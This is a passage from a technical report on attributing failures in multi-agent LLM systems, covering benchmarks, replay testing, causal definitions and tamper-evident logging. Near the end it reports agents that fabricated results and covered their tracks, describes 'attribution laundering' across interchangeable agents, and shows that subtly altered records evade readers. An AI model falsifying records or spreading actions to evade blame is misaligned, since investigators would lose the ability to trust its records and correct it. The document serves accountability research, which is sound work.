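A run can contain several decisive errors. Zhang and colleagues define the decisive step as the one where the earliest of these errors occurs.

Chen and colleagues define the decisive step as the earliest point from which every feasible continuation of the run fails. If a later agent has the job of catching a mistake, they consider the run recoverable until that agent misses it. In their example, one agent invents a fact, and two steps later a verifier that should detect such errors lets it through, so the decisive step is the verifier's.

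In the case of the deleted accounts, both definitions point to the orchestrator's instruction, because no later agent could have stopped the deletions. Now suppose the company adds a checking agent that must compare every deletion instruction with the policy report before the deletion agent receives it.

| Step | Agent | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search agent | Returns a list of 4,000 accounts |
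| 2 | Policy agent | Reports that 300 are under legal hold |
| 3 | Orchestrator | Writes an instruction that omits the hold |
| 4 | Checking agent | Approves the instruction without reading the report |
| 5 | Deletion agent | Deletes all 4,000 accounts |

Correcting either step 3 or step 4 would have saved the 300 accounts. Under the first definition, step 3 is decisive because it came earlier, so the orchestrator is responsible. Under the second, the checking agent is responsible because the run was still recoverable after step 3 and the agent missed that chance.

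Both answers are useful. An engineer needs to look at the orchestrator to stop bad instructions at their source, and at the checking agent to find out why a safeguard failed. But if an outside vendor supplied the checking agent, the choice of definition determines, before anyone has read the contract, whether an investigator's report names that vendor's product.

Inevitability is also hard to apply literally. A language model's output varies, so the deletion agent could nearly always still stop to ask a question. Taken literally, the failure became inevitable only when the deletions ran. The rule about roles makes step 4 decisive, but it works only if somebody specified in advance which agent had to check what.

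The first definition is also ambiguous about what happens after the correction. Zhang and colleagues assume that the later steps are correct too, while Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, let the run continue from the corrected step. A run with two independent mistakes, each enough to cause the failure, has a decisive error under Zhang and colleagues' assumption but may have none if the run simply continues.

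### Who&When, the first benchmark

Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark called Who&When from 184 failed runs. In 126 of them, a program called CaptainAgent had assembled a team of agents specifically for the question. The other 58 came from Magentic-One, whose orchestrator keeps ledgers. The questions came from two public test sets, GAIA and AssistantBench, and many required the agents to find information on the web.

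Three experts divided the logs among themselves. For each log, they named one agent, one step and the reason for the failure, and noted whether they were certain. Each expert was uncertain about 15% to 30% of their labels. The three discussed those cases until they agreed, then checked one another's work. The labelling took about 84 hours, or nearly half an hour per failure.

The researchers then gave the logs to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, in three ways. In the all-at-once method, the model reads the whole log and names an agent and a step. In the step-by-step method, it reads one step at a time and stops at the first one it considers a mistake. In binary search, it chooses the half of the log that it thinks contains the mistake, then repeats this with the chosen half until one step remains. The table gives the results when the model also had the correct answer to the question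 the agents had failed to answer.

| Method | Right agent, CaptainAgent | Right agent, Magentic-One | Right step, CaptainAgent | Right step, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 12.0% | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| All-at-once | 54.3% | 55.2% | 12.5% | 5.3% |
| Step-by-step | 35.2% | 34.5% | 25.5% | 7.0% |
| Binary search | 44.1% | 51.7% | 24.0% | 6.9% |

Reading the whole log helped the model name the agent but not the step. On the CaptainAgent runs, the all-at-once method found the right step less often than random guessing. The study's headline figures are 53.5% for agents, from the all-at-once method, and 14.2% for steps, from the step-by-step method. Each is an average over both kinds of system, with and without the correct answer.

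Step accuracy fell to nearly zero on the longest Magentic-One logs, which had 93 to 130 steps. The all-at-once method scored 43% on the Magentic-One runs when any answer within five steps of the right one counted as correct.

All three methods were more reliable in aggregate. Across the Magentic-One runs, each method attributed failures most often to the web-browsing agent, as the experts did. This can help a developer decide which agent to improve, but it is less useful to an investigator who has to explain a single run.

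### TraceElephant and the value of complete traces

The Who&When logs contain what each agent wrote but not the full input it received, so a developer may not be able to tell whether an agent ignored a warning or never received it. Chen and colleagues examined the 184 cases and concluded that in at least 21% of them, a developer could not reliably attribute the failure from the outputs alone.

Their own benchmark, TraceElephant, includes the inputs. They ran three systems 380 times and kept the 220 runs that failed: 85 from CaptainAgent, 91 from Magentic-One and 44 from SWE-Agent. SWE-Agent is a single programming agent, so they treated its planning, coordinating and tool-using parts as separate components. A program placed between each system and its language model copied every request and response, so each step has its complete input, its output and any tool results. Each trace also has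 metadata on the task, the agents, their prompts and tools, and the system's design and code. The researchers kept a working copy of each system so others could rerun it.

Three experts labelled the failures in much the same way as for Who&When. Chen and colleagues measured agreement between the experts' first, independent labels with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.72 for agents and 0.64 for steps, so even with complete traces, experts often disagreed about the step until they talked it over. The experts had divided the traces among themselves, and it is unclear how many traces these figures cover.

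The best method that relied only on reading the record used GPT-4o as an agent that could look up the input and output of any step before answering. When it was given the correct answer to the task, it identified the right agent in 65.9% of cases and the right step in 30.3%. Chen and colleagues then removed parts of the record.

| What the method could read | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
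| Full traces | 66% | 30% |
| No metadata | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| No metadata or inputs | 54% | 17% |

They describe the benefit of full traces as a gain of 22% for agents and 76% for steps. These are relative gains:

66 / 54 ≈ 1.22 and 30 / 17 ≈ 1.76.

Accuracy rises by 12 percentage points for agents and 13 for steps, or about 26 more correct agents and 29 more correct steps in 220 cases. The relative gain is much larger for steps because step accuracy started lower. Chen and colleagues conclude that finding the step depends more on complete records than finding the agent does, but this holds only for the relative measure. They also describe these relative gains as drops, although the drops measured from the full traces are 18% for agents and 43% for steps.

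Losing the inputs reduced success at identifying the responsible step nearly as much as losing both the inputs and the metadata. The inputs are the assembled contexts, which many systems don't store, so investigators will often work under conditions closer to those in the bottom rows of the table.

Results by type of agent are less clear. Agents that browsed the web or edited code caused about half of the failures, more than orchestrators or planners did. Chen and colleagues also report how often their method identified each type, giving 38% for Magentic-One's orchestrator and 22% for CaptainAgent's web agents. But if web agents caused half of CaptainAgent's failures and the method identified only 22% of those, getting every other case right would give an overall accuracy of 61%, below the reported 67%. The breakdown may measure something else, so it isn't good evidence that orchestrators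 are easier or harder to identify than other agents.

The researchers also tested whether rerunning the system helps. Their program proposes up to three steps where the mistake may have occurred and predicts what the agent would have written at each one without it. It then replays the run to that step, changes the agent's input to steer it away from the mistake, and examines the next three steps. Step accuracy rose from 30.3% to 33.3%, or about seven more cases, and agent accuracy rose from 65.9% to 66.7%.

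The program stops after three steps because many runs failed even after a correction, and because longer replays vary more by chance. It therefore tests only whether the agent's behaviour improves in the short term. Both definitions of the decisive step concern the outcome of the whole run, which usually can't be determined from three steps.

### Later methods

The clearest sign of progress since 2025 comes from two studies that used GPT-4o on the Who&When benchmark without giving it the correct answers. The best of the original three methods found the right step in 16.6% of the CaptainAgent runs and 8.8% of the Magentic-One runs. In October 2026, Liao and colleagues reached 50.0% and 32.8%. Because both studies used the same model, most of that improvement must come from the method.

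The method first finds the step where the failure became visible. It turns the log into a graph linking each step to the steps whose information it used, then works backwards along the graph and marks where errors entered, spread or were corrected. It also looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. This produces at most four candidates. The model then judges, without rerunning anything, which correction would have prevented the failure.

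The method also includes rules for assigning responsibility, such as when to blame the agent that wrote a plan and when to blame the agent that carried it out, so some of the gain may come from following the labellers' conventions more closely. The method scored lower with three newer models than with GPT-4o, which suggests that its instructions suit GPT-4o particularly well.

*CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) provides the fairest comparison between methods, because it reran ten earlier ones under the same conditions. All the methods were given the correct answers to the Who&When tasks. With GLM-5.3-Flash, the all-at-once method found the right step in 9.8% of the 184 cases and the step-by-step method in 30.4%. The best earlier method, CORRECT, which draws on patterns from past errors, found it in 44.6%. The paper's own method found it in 46.7% and named the right agent in 66.3%. Its four-case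 lead over CORRECT is well within the margin of error. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, a more capable model, it scored 46.2% for steps and 69.6% for agents.

Like BackTracker, the tool for tracing break-ins, this method starts from the result and works backwards. It connects steps through assignments, changes of speaker, and shared distinctive numbers, identifiers or quotations. The model then reads the connected steps in detail and the rest in outline, and has to choose one of the connected steps as the one responsible. In the case of the deleted accounts, the orchestrator wrote the final message, so the method would include all of the orchestrator's steps, among them the faulty instruction. The model would still have to notice that the hold was missing.

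Luo and colleagues also used LongRCA, a newer benchmark of 1,140 failed runs that average 156 steps. Without access to the correct answers, their method found the right step in 23.6% of these runs and came within five steps in 36.2%. Some of the difficulty comes from the backward search. In runs with several agents, the connected steps included the right one only 78.9% of the time, so even a perfect judge would have missed it in the other 21.1%.

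Under LongRCA's rule for handoffs, the step that issued an instruction is responsible if the instruction already contains the decisive error, and the recipient's step is responsible if the recipient departs from a sound instruction. With the checking agent in place, this rule would probably still point to the orchestrator, since no agent corrected its error.

Two other groups trained small networks to score the steps. The network in *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) reached 81.0% accuracy for agents and 63.3% for steps on test data from the same collection as its training data. On Who&When, without further training, its accuracy was 45.7% for agents and 20.1% for steps. The network was more useful when the researchers gave its predictions to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger model, whose step accuracy on Who&When rose from 22.3% to 43.5%.

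*ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) feeds the trace to an open model and scores each step using the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading, rather than asking a model for a verdict. On Who&When, this method found the right step in 45.4% of the CaptainAgent runs and 33.3% of the Magentic-One runs.

The table gives each group's best overall step accuracy on Who&When. The figure for Liao and colleagues is the average of their two results, weighted by the number of runs.

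| Source | Model | Runs | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | GLM-5.3-Flash | 184 | 46.7% |
| Liao and colleagues | GPT-4o | 184 | 44.6% |
| Jiang and colleagues | DeepSeek-V4-Pro with a trained network | 184 | 43.5% |
| Jin and colleagues | Qwen3.5-27B with a trained network | 182 | 41.6% |

The table suggests that several quite different approaches now find the right step in a little under half of these cases. It can't be used to rank the four methods, because the models differ, Luo and colleagues supplied the correct answers while Liao and colleagues did not, and the gap between first and last is only about nine cases.

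Results on TraceElephant are even harder to compare. Jin and colleagues report 35.7% for its CaptainAgent runs and 27.0% for its Magentic-One runs, leaving out SWE-Agent. Chen and colleagues had reached 32.9% and 33.0% with reruns. But with the all-at-once method, Jin and colleagues got 14.9% and 8.2% using GPT-5.6 Luna, while Chen and colleagues got 29.4% and 25.2% using the much older GPT-4o. A newer model is unlikely to be that much worse at the same task, so the two groups probably set it up differently.

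### Planted errors

Because labelling real failures is slow, some researchers plant errors at known steps. Who&When Pro, which *CatchBench* (2026) describes, has 12,326 traces with planted errors. Jin and colleagues trained their method on part of its text data. The method found the right step in 91.4% of held-out cases, about twice their best result on Who&When.

High scores for locating planted errors may not reflect an ability to diagnose failures. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined 311 Who&When Pro traces from an agent that plays text games. To plant an error, the benchmark's creators had added an instruction to the agent's prompt at one step and then let the run resume. The resumed steps contained no reasoning text, so in 310 of the 311 traces the error was at the last step with any reasoning. A program could find it by checking only which steps contained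 reasoning text.

GPT-4.1, which had no training on these traces, found the error in 58.8% of them. Models that Xu and Gao trained on the benchmark's labels found it in at least 99.7%. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the steps after the error, the trained models' accuracy fell by between 31 and 99 percentage points, while GPT-4.1's fell by about four. The trained models had learned to rely on where the reasoning stopped. Xu and Gao did not test Jin and colleagues' method, so it is unknown whether its 91.4% depends on similar clues.

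Another benchmark, AFTraj, mixes planted errors with ones that agents made on their own. A simple classifier that saw only the words of the current step tied with GPT-4.1 at 50.3% overall. The classifier scored 65.7% on planted errors and 20.0% on natural ones, while GPT-4.1 scored 48.1% and 54.5%. Subject matter may explain some of the difference, because all the coding failures had planted errors and most of the natural errors came from general agent tasks. Still, investigators deal with natural errors, so the lower scores on Who&When and TraceElephant are a better guide for them.

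### How benchmark cases differ from incidents

In a benchmark, somebody already knows that the run failed, usually because the final answer was wrong or a software test did not pass. In the case of the deleted accounts, every component reported success, so an investigator might first have to find the right run among thousands, months later. The methods also benefit from knowing the correct result. Without it, the best reading method's accuracy at identifying the responsible step on TraceElephant fell from 30.3% to 26.1%. For the deleted accounts, an investigator would have to tell the model that the company had a duty to preserve them.

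The runs are also short. CaptainAgent runs in Who&When average about nine steps, and Magentic-One runs average about 52. The invented tree of 85 agents makes 1,700 tool calls, roughly 11 times the average number of steps in LongRCA. Zhang et al. and Chen et al. both assume that exactly one agent acts at each step, so the order of events is always clear. When agents work in parallel, there may be no single "earliest error", because two mistakes may have no definite order.

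No agent had deleted or rewritten entries in the benchmark logs to mislead later readers. Chen and colleagues measured the harm done by missing inputs, but a false entry could do more harm than a missing one, since a model might confidently attribute the failure to the wrong agent.

The requirement to name one culprit may matter most. With the checking agent in place, both the orchestrator and the checking agent made a mistake, but the scoring rules would accept only one of them as the answer. Other contributing decisions, such as letting the deletion agent work without approval, don't appear as steps in the log, so an attribution method that has to choose a logged step can't identify them, even though requiring approval might be the best way to prevent another loss.

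Attribution methods can still save an investigator time by producing a shortlist of steps. On TraceElephant's CaptainAgent runs, Jin and colleagues' method ranked the right step first in 35.7% of cases but placed it among the top five in 78.0%. An investigator could closely read those five steps and their inputs. Each would remain a hypothesis on Sardianos and colleagues' proposed scale of evidence until someone tested it by changing the step and rerunning the system.

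## Testing a cause by running the system again

Lawyers and engineers commonly test a suspected cause by asking whether the harm would have occurred without it. This is the but-for test.

After most accidents, people have to answer this by reasoning, because nobody can repeat the accident. With software, an investigator can sometimes answer it by replay. For the deleted accounts, the investigator would restore the database and every agent's context to their state just before the deletion instruction, add "except the 300 under legal hold" to that instruction, let the system run, and count the accounts left at the end.

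### Changing one step, with a control

A good result after the change isn't enough to show that the original instruction was the cause, because the accounts might have survived a second run anyway. As a control, the investigator also needs to replay the run several times from the same point with the original instruction.

In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) simulated the back office of an online retailer and collected 62 runs in which an agent reliably failed its task. A second model read each run, picked one step and wrote a replacement for the action taken there. A program restored the state before that step, checking that every earlier result matched the record exactly. Five times, it carried out the replacement and let the original agent continue. As a control, it repeated the agent's own action from the same step five times.

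When the program repeated the agent's own action at a randomly chosen step, the agent succeeded 27.7% of the time without any correction. When the replay started at the first irreversible action, such as a refund, the agent succeeded only 3.5% of the time, though the researchers had kept only runs where this rate was at most 20%. The chance of succeeding without a correction therefore depends on where the replay starts. Corrections from the best of 13 models raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points compared with repeating the original action. There were five runs that no model could repair.

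In one run, an agent handling late deliveries failed because its email to the customer was missing or incomplete. The models proposed different changes.

| Change | Successes with the change | Successes with the original action |
|---|---|---|
| A new email at step 43 (nine models) | 4 or 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Looking up a particular order at step 34 (two models) | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| A different refund at step 42 (one model) | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

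The first two changes both helped, although the evidence for the second is weak. If the second change had made no difference, there would still have been a 1 in 12 chance that all three successes came from the runs with the change. Replay can show that a change would have prevented a failure without showing where the failure began. Canale and Soulis point out that if an agent skips the policy at step 5 and issues a wrong refund at step 40, the run can be corrected at either step.

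Other experiments do less to rule out luck. In *CausalFlow*, Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026) tried three replacements for each step and counted the step as responsible if any of them led to success. If each rerun had a 27.7% chance of succeeding by luck, at least one of the three would succeed 62% of the time. The study reports repairing 555 of 1,299 failed runs, but it reran the task only for programming problems. A model predicted the outcome of the other 354 repairs.

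A correct final result can also be misleading, because a rerun can reach it without fixing the original problem. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that had to find how often it snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over ten years. The pages they retrieved lacked the data. In a rerun, the agents gave the accepted answer, 30%, but acknowledged that they had relied on general historical patterns.

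### Why a rerun can turn out differently

A language model normally chooses each word at random, favouring likelier ones. Developers can make it always choose the likeliest word by setting its "temperature" to 0. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, explains that this doesn't make a hosted model fully repeatable. Computers round numbers, so the order of additions affects the result. For example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. On a shared server, the order can depend on how many requests the server is processing together. A tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely words the model chooses, and everything the agent does afterwards may change.

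Luan and colleagues measured the effect on three multi-agent systems at temperature 0. When they restarted 536 failed runs from the beginning, the same failure recurred in 68% of attempts. They also reran 54 successful runs three times each, and 39 of them failed at least once.

Tools and data change too. In one of these runs, Wikipedia answered a request normally the first time but returned a "too many requests" error during the replay. In the deleted-accounts example, the database has changed because the accounts are gone.

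The model may also have changed, since a provider can update or retire it without notice, and the investigator would then be testing a different system. Sardianos and colleagues accept that in such cases it may be impossible to estimate the effect of the change being tested, and they would make no causal claim. These differences are a problem because examiners are expected to produce findings that another examiner can reproduce. Gruber and Hilgert consider them a basic challenge for investigations of agents, because identical inputs need not leave identical traces.

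*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) achieved exact replay on self-hosted models by fixing the weights and random seeds and running one replay at a time on an otherwise idle server. When the server processed requests in batches, replays were no longer exact, even in a mode meant to make results independent of the batch. A company that uses a provider's hosted model can't impose these conditions, so it has to rely on repeated runs and statistics.

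### What to save for a replay

The proposals by Luan and colleagues and by Sardianos and colleagues together suggest the following list.

| What to save | Why a replay needs it |
|---|---|
| The task, settings and starting state, including a copy of any database | To restart the system as it was |
| The exact model version, sampling settings and random seed | To run the same model in the same way |
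| Every request to a model and its response | To reproduce the decisions before the change |
| Every tool call and its result | To supply the same information without repeating the action |
| The order of events and their dependencies | To match each request with the right stored response |

SymTrace, a tool by Luan and colleagues, restarts the system and intercepts each request to a model or tool. If the request matches the stored one at that position, SymTrace returns the stored response; otherwise it stops. At the step under test, it lets the system run live again. The model's randomness therefore can't alter anything before that step.

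This raised the original failure's recurrence rate from 68% to 81%. In most cases, the tool reproduced only two or three stored events before the live part began. When it reproduced nine or more, the recurrence rate was about 26 percentage points higher than with a full rerun.

Stored responses are less useful after the change. Given a corrected instruction, the deletion agent might query the database for accounts under hold. It didn't run that query originally, so the record contains no response to it. The investigator needs a working copy of the database, disconnected from the real one so that a replay can't delete anything else. Copying an outside company's agent or a person who answered an email is much harder. Shah avoided the problem by using simulated tools and left tools with real side effects out of scope.

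### What repeated runs can establish

Suppose the investigator replays the run 20 times with the corrected instruction, and the 300 accounts survive every time. The probability of losing them may still be above zero. If it is p, the chance of 20 runs without a loss is (1 − p)²⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139.

So 20 harmless runs are compatible with a probability of harm as high as 13.9%. More runs lower the bound slowly.

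| Runs, none with harm | 95% upper bound on the probability of harm |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45.1% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

Replaying the original instruction as a control is just as important. If the accounts disappear in all 20 of those replays, the same calculation gives a probability of loss of at least 86.1%. The correction then lowers that probability by at least 72 percentage points, with at least 90% confidence because either bound could be wrong. But if the original instruction leads to a loss only 5% of the time, 20 harmless runs after the correction are weak evidence that it worked, because they would occur 36% of the time even if it had no effect.

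These figures assume that the runs are independent and that the replay matches the original conditions. If the replay uses a newer model, 299 runs give a precise estimate of how that model behaves, which may differ from how the original model behaved.

Repeated runs also differ slightly from the but-for test, because they estimate how often harm follows a change rather than what would have happened on that one occasion. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) proposes inferring the random choices behind the original run and reusing them in the altered one. In an experiment on controlling a mobile network, this gave more accurate answers than running the system again. However, it requires access to the model's workings and a simulator of its surroundings, which an investigator may not have.

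### Finding the last step that could have changed the outcome

Shah's method, Causal Agent Replay, can test a step without anyone writing a correction. It keeps everything before the step, reruns the same model at that step, and lets the run continue. If harm becomes less likely, the outcome depended on chance at that step or a later one.

Restarting from one step also reruns every later step, so a step that doesn't matter can look influential. Suppose only the fifth of ten steps matters, and the model makes a safe choice there 90% of the time but made an unsafe one in the recorded run. Restarting from any of the first five steps lowers the probability of harm to 10%, so all five look equally influential. Restarting from step 6 leaves the probability at 100%. Shah's rule selects the last step at which a new decision still makes a clear difference, which here is step 5.

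The rule can miss the original mistake. If the deletion agent stopped to ask a question in 30% of reruns, the rule would select the agent's decision to go ahead, not the orchestrator's faulty instruction. In this respect, the rule resembles Chen and colleagues' definition of the decisive step as the point where failure became inevitable.

Shah also tested a case in which harm occurred only if two steps both went wrong. Testing the steps separately overstated their combined effect, so Shah used the Shapley value, which averages each step's effect over the possible combinations of the other steps. The resulting values were 0.44 and 0.45, close to the correct value of 0.455 for each step. Both this test and the test of the rule used small artificial models with known answers. They show that the calculations work, but they don't show that the method can explain a real incident.

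The survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes C3, a related method for agents that cooperate. C3 fixes the history before one agent's decision, samples other messages or actions for that agent, and compares the outcomes. Chen and colleagues' reruns on TraceElephant improved step accuracy by only three percentage points, a reminder that replay alone doesn't reveal which steps to test.

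### When another agent would have stepped in

Suppose the company also has a backup agent that checks the list ten minutes later and deletes any accounts still there. In the actual run, the first deletion agent deleted all 4,000, so the backup did nothing. When the investigator removes the first agent and replays the run, the backup deletes the accounts instead. The accounts are lost either way, so the but-for test implies that the first agent did not cause the loss, even though it deleted them in the actual run.

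Somebody could exploit this by spreading an act across interchangeable agents so that removing any one of them makes no difference. Sardianos and colleagues call this "attribution laundering."

Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, offers a definition that handles such cases. An event X is a cause of a harm if three conditions hold:

1. X and the harm both happened.
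2. There is a set W of other facts such that, if W stays as it actually was, changing X prevents the harm.
3. No smaller part of X meets the second condition.

If W is empty, the second condition is the but-for test. In the example, let F be 1 if the first agent deletes the accounts, B be 1 if the backup does, and H be 1 if the accounts are lost. The backup acts exactly when the first agent doesn't, so B = 1 − F, and H is 1 if either agent acts.

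| Situation | F | B | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual run | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| First agent removed | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| First agent removed, backup's inaction held fixed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the first agent's action is a cause, with the backup's inaction as W. In a replay, the investigator would remove the first agent and block the backup. W may contain only facts from the actual run, so the investigator can't invent behaviour for the backup to get a convenient answer.

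The last row helps someone asking what destroyed the accounts to distinguish the agent that acted from the backup that was only ready to act. An engineer who wants to prevent another loss could reasonably object that the row describes a situation that would never have arisen, since removing the first agent would achieve nothing while the backup remained.

### When both agents acted

Now suppose agents only mark accounts for deletion, and at midnight the database deletes every account with at least one mark. Two agents have each marked all 300 accounts.

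Both agents acted, so the investigator can no longer hold the backup's inaction fixed. If the investigator removes one agent's marks and keeps the other's, the accounts still disappear, so neither agent's action is a cause on its own under Halpern's definition. Removing both sets of marks saves the accounts, so the two actions together are the cause, and each is part of it. Halpern notes that what people ordinarily call a cause is often only part of a cause in this sense.

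An investigator who tests single events will therefore find nothing. Sardianos and colleagues describe a search that tests one event or agent at a time, with sets W up to a stated size, and they say a failed search should never count as exoneration.

The transcripts alone may not be enough to tell whether both actions contributed. If the database had deleted accounts immediately, the second agent's command would have arrived too late to do anything. Du and Chen therefore first discard commands whose effects never reached the outcome. They simulated pairs of accidents with identical records, in which a second command either took effect or was physically locked out. Methods that used only the record gave the same answer for both accidents in a pair. For the deleted accounts, the database's own log would show whether the second command took effect.

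Du and Chen's method matched the correct answer in every simulated accident, while testing one event at a time failed when either of two commands alone would have caused the accident. The correct answers used the same definition of responsibility as the method, which makes the perfect score less impressive. Computing time also doubled with each additional candidate cause.

They also ran a team of agents on school mathematics problems, with three agents solving each problem and another combining their answers. In 138 of 145 failures, a solver and the combining agent were jointly responsible. This result depends on the duty the researchers gave the combining agent, but it suggests that searching for a single responsible agent will often miss another that should have caught the mistake.

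### HANSARD's measure of joint effects

Sardianos and colleagues propose a number that shows when harm came from a combination of agents. Let v(S) be the fall in the probability of harm when an investigator removes the agents in S and lets the others adapt. If A is the set of all the agents, the "synergy residual" is

ρ = (v(A) − Σ v({a})) / v(A),

where the sum adds up the effects of removing each agent a alone. The formula applies only if removing all the agents makes harm less likely.

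For two interchangeable agents, removing either one alone changes nothing but removing both prevents the harm, so ρ = (1 − 0) / 1 = 1. For two agents in series, removing either one is enough to prevent the harm, so ρ = (1 − 2) / 1 = −1.

Sardianos and colleagues also use Shapley values to divide v(A) among the agents, citing Mu and Najib's *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). The table adds a third arrangement, in which an orchestrator directs two interchangeable deletion agents.

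| Arrangement | Effect of removing each agent alone | ρ | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two interchangeable agents | 0, 0 | 1 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Two agents in series | 1, 1 | −1 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Orchestrator and two interchangeable agents | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |

ρ is useful for distinguishing the arrangements in the first two rows, which have the same Shapley values. It is less useful in the third row, where it is 0, just as it would be if the orchestrator acted alone, so an investigator couldn't tell from ρ that there were interchangeable agents below the orchestrator. More generally, ρ can't be above 0 if removing the orchestrator completely prevents the harm and removing any other agent doesn't make harm more likely. An investigator could apply the formula to the two deletion agents alone, which gives 1, but would first have to suspect that they were interchangeable.

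Sardianos and colleagues warn that 1 − ρ is not the share of harm due to individuals. The measure also doesn't reveal intent, since a company that runs a spare agent for reliability gets the same value as somebody trying to avoid blame. HANSARD is an untested design, and the researchers acknowledge that they have not calibrated the measure or studied systems that mix interchangeable agents with agents in series.

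Large systems would be difficult to test this way. In the earlier tree of 85 agents, estimating ρ with 20 runs per condition would take 1,740 runs: 20 with the system unchanged, 20 with all the agents removed, and 20 for each agent removed alone. The individual effects all use the same estimate for the unchanged system, so an error of one percentage point in that estimate would change their sum by 0.85. When v(A) is close to 1, ρ would change by about the same amount. Searching for causes with one other agent held fixed would require another 7,140 conditions, or 142,800 runs.

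### Causes, blame and human judgement

An agent can cause harm without doing anything wrong. Du and Chen describe a malicious agent that does harm only if it receives a message from a particular innocent agent. Removing that message prevents the harm, so an accurate replay identifies it as a cause. In 600 simulated incidents, this kind of trap and a similar one always made the innocent agent a cause. Du and Chen therefore blame an agent only if it also broke a predefined duty. This protects the innocent agent, but blame then depends heavily on the duties. When they changed only the standard of duty, the finding of blame changed in 69.8% of cases.

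The choice of causal definition also affects how much responsibility each agent is assigned. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) proposes two further properties that a definition of cause should have when several agents act in sequence. In simulated games of Goofspiel, a card game, Halpern's modified definition often failed to satisfy them. Correcting for this changed the agents' responsibility scores, and the largest total change was between 50% and 112%, depending on the scoring method.

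In a 2026 experiment by Saxena and colleagues, cited by Sardianos and colleagues, no formal measure consistently matched people's judgements, so those judgements don't settle which score is right. One likely reason for the mismatch is that people consider more than what would have happened otherwise, such as how unexpected an action was.

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) describes an experiment in which a person set a harmless goal and an AI used illegal means to achieve it. Participants rated the AI higher than the person on causality and blame. If removing either the person's goal or the AI's action would have prevented the harm, a Shapley calculation would assign half of the harm to each.

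## Records that can be altered or incomplete

A replay is only as accurate as the record it starts from. If somebody has changed the stored copy of the orchestrator's instruction, an investigator who reruns the system from that copy will get precise results, but they will describe a different run from the one under investigation.

In most systems, the program that runs an agent also writes the record of what the agent did. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) audited 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting that program. Thirteen kept no such record, and the other three kept only a log that the program itself writes. As Sardianos and colleagues put it, "the record is produced by the suspects". Most such records are probably accurate, but an investigator with only one account of a run can't tell which ones aren't.

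### Error, omission and deliberate alteration

An error is an entry that is wrong by accident. In the case of the deleted accounts, a slow database clock could make the deletions seem to come before the instruction that caused them. An omission is an event with no entry, for example if a full disk kept the software from saving the policy agent's report. A deliberate alteration is an entry that somebody rewrote, removed or invented to mislead. After the loss, somebody might add "except accounts under legal hold" to the stored instruction, which would shift the blame to the deletion agent.

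Records can omit events without any bad intent. SWE-agent, a widely used programming agent, accepts one tool call per turn. When the model sends three, the software rejects the reply and prompts the model for a single call, but records neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues found that SWE-agent had left replies out of its records, for this or one other reason, in 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5, although every entry in those records was true. Among 365 unaltered records from five programs, 33 would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent.

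Agents have also tampered with evidence. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, a May 2026 report by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, documented 44 incidents of agents acting against their users' intentions. In some of these, agents fabricated results or tried to cover their tracks. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they examined from the attack on Hugging Face.

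Careful reading is a poor way to detect altered records. Dai and colleagues made one change in each of 115 records and asked three models and a panel of people whether each record had been altered.

| Reader | Altered records judged altered | Clean records judged altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

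The researchers deliberately made the changes subtle. Before using them, they confirmed that a strong model could not pick out the altered copies even when it was also given the originals. Clumsier changes would be easier to notice.

### How a hash chain reveals a changed entry

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint, and even a small change to the text changes the fingerprint. In a hash chain, the software computes each entry's fingerprint from the entry and the previous entry's fingerprint.

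Suppose the deletion agent's log records three batches: 1,700 accounts, then the 300 under legal hold, then 2,000. A toy hash function multiplies the previous fingerprint by 10 (starting from 0), adds the number of accounts, divides by 97 and keeps the remainder as the new fingerprint. For the batch of 1,700, the remainder is 51. For the batch of 300, the sum is 510 + 300 = 810, which leaves 34. For the batch of 2,000, the sum is 340 + 2,000 = 2,340, which leaves 12.

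| Accounts in the batch | Original fingerprint | Recomputed after changing 300 to 30 | If the software never recorded the 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 | 51 | 51 | 51 |
| 300 | 34 | 55 | – |
| 2,000 | 12 | 28 | 85 |

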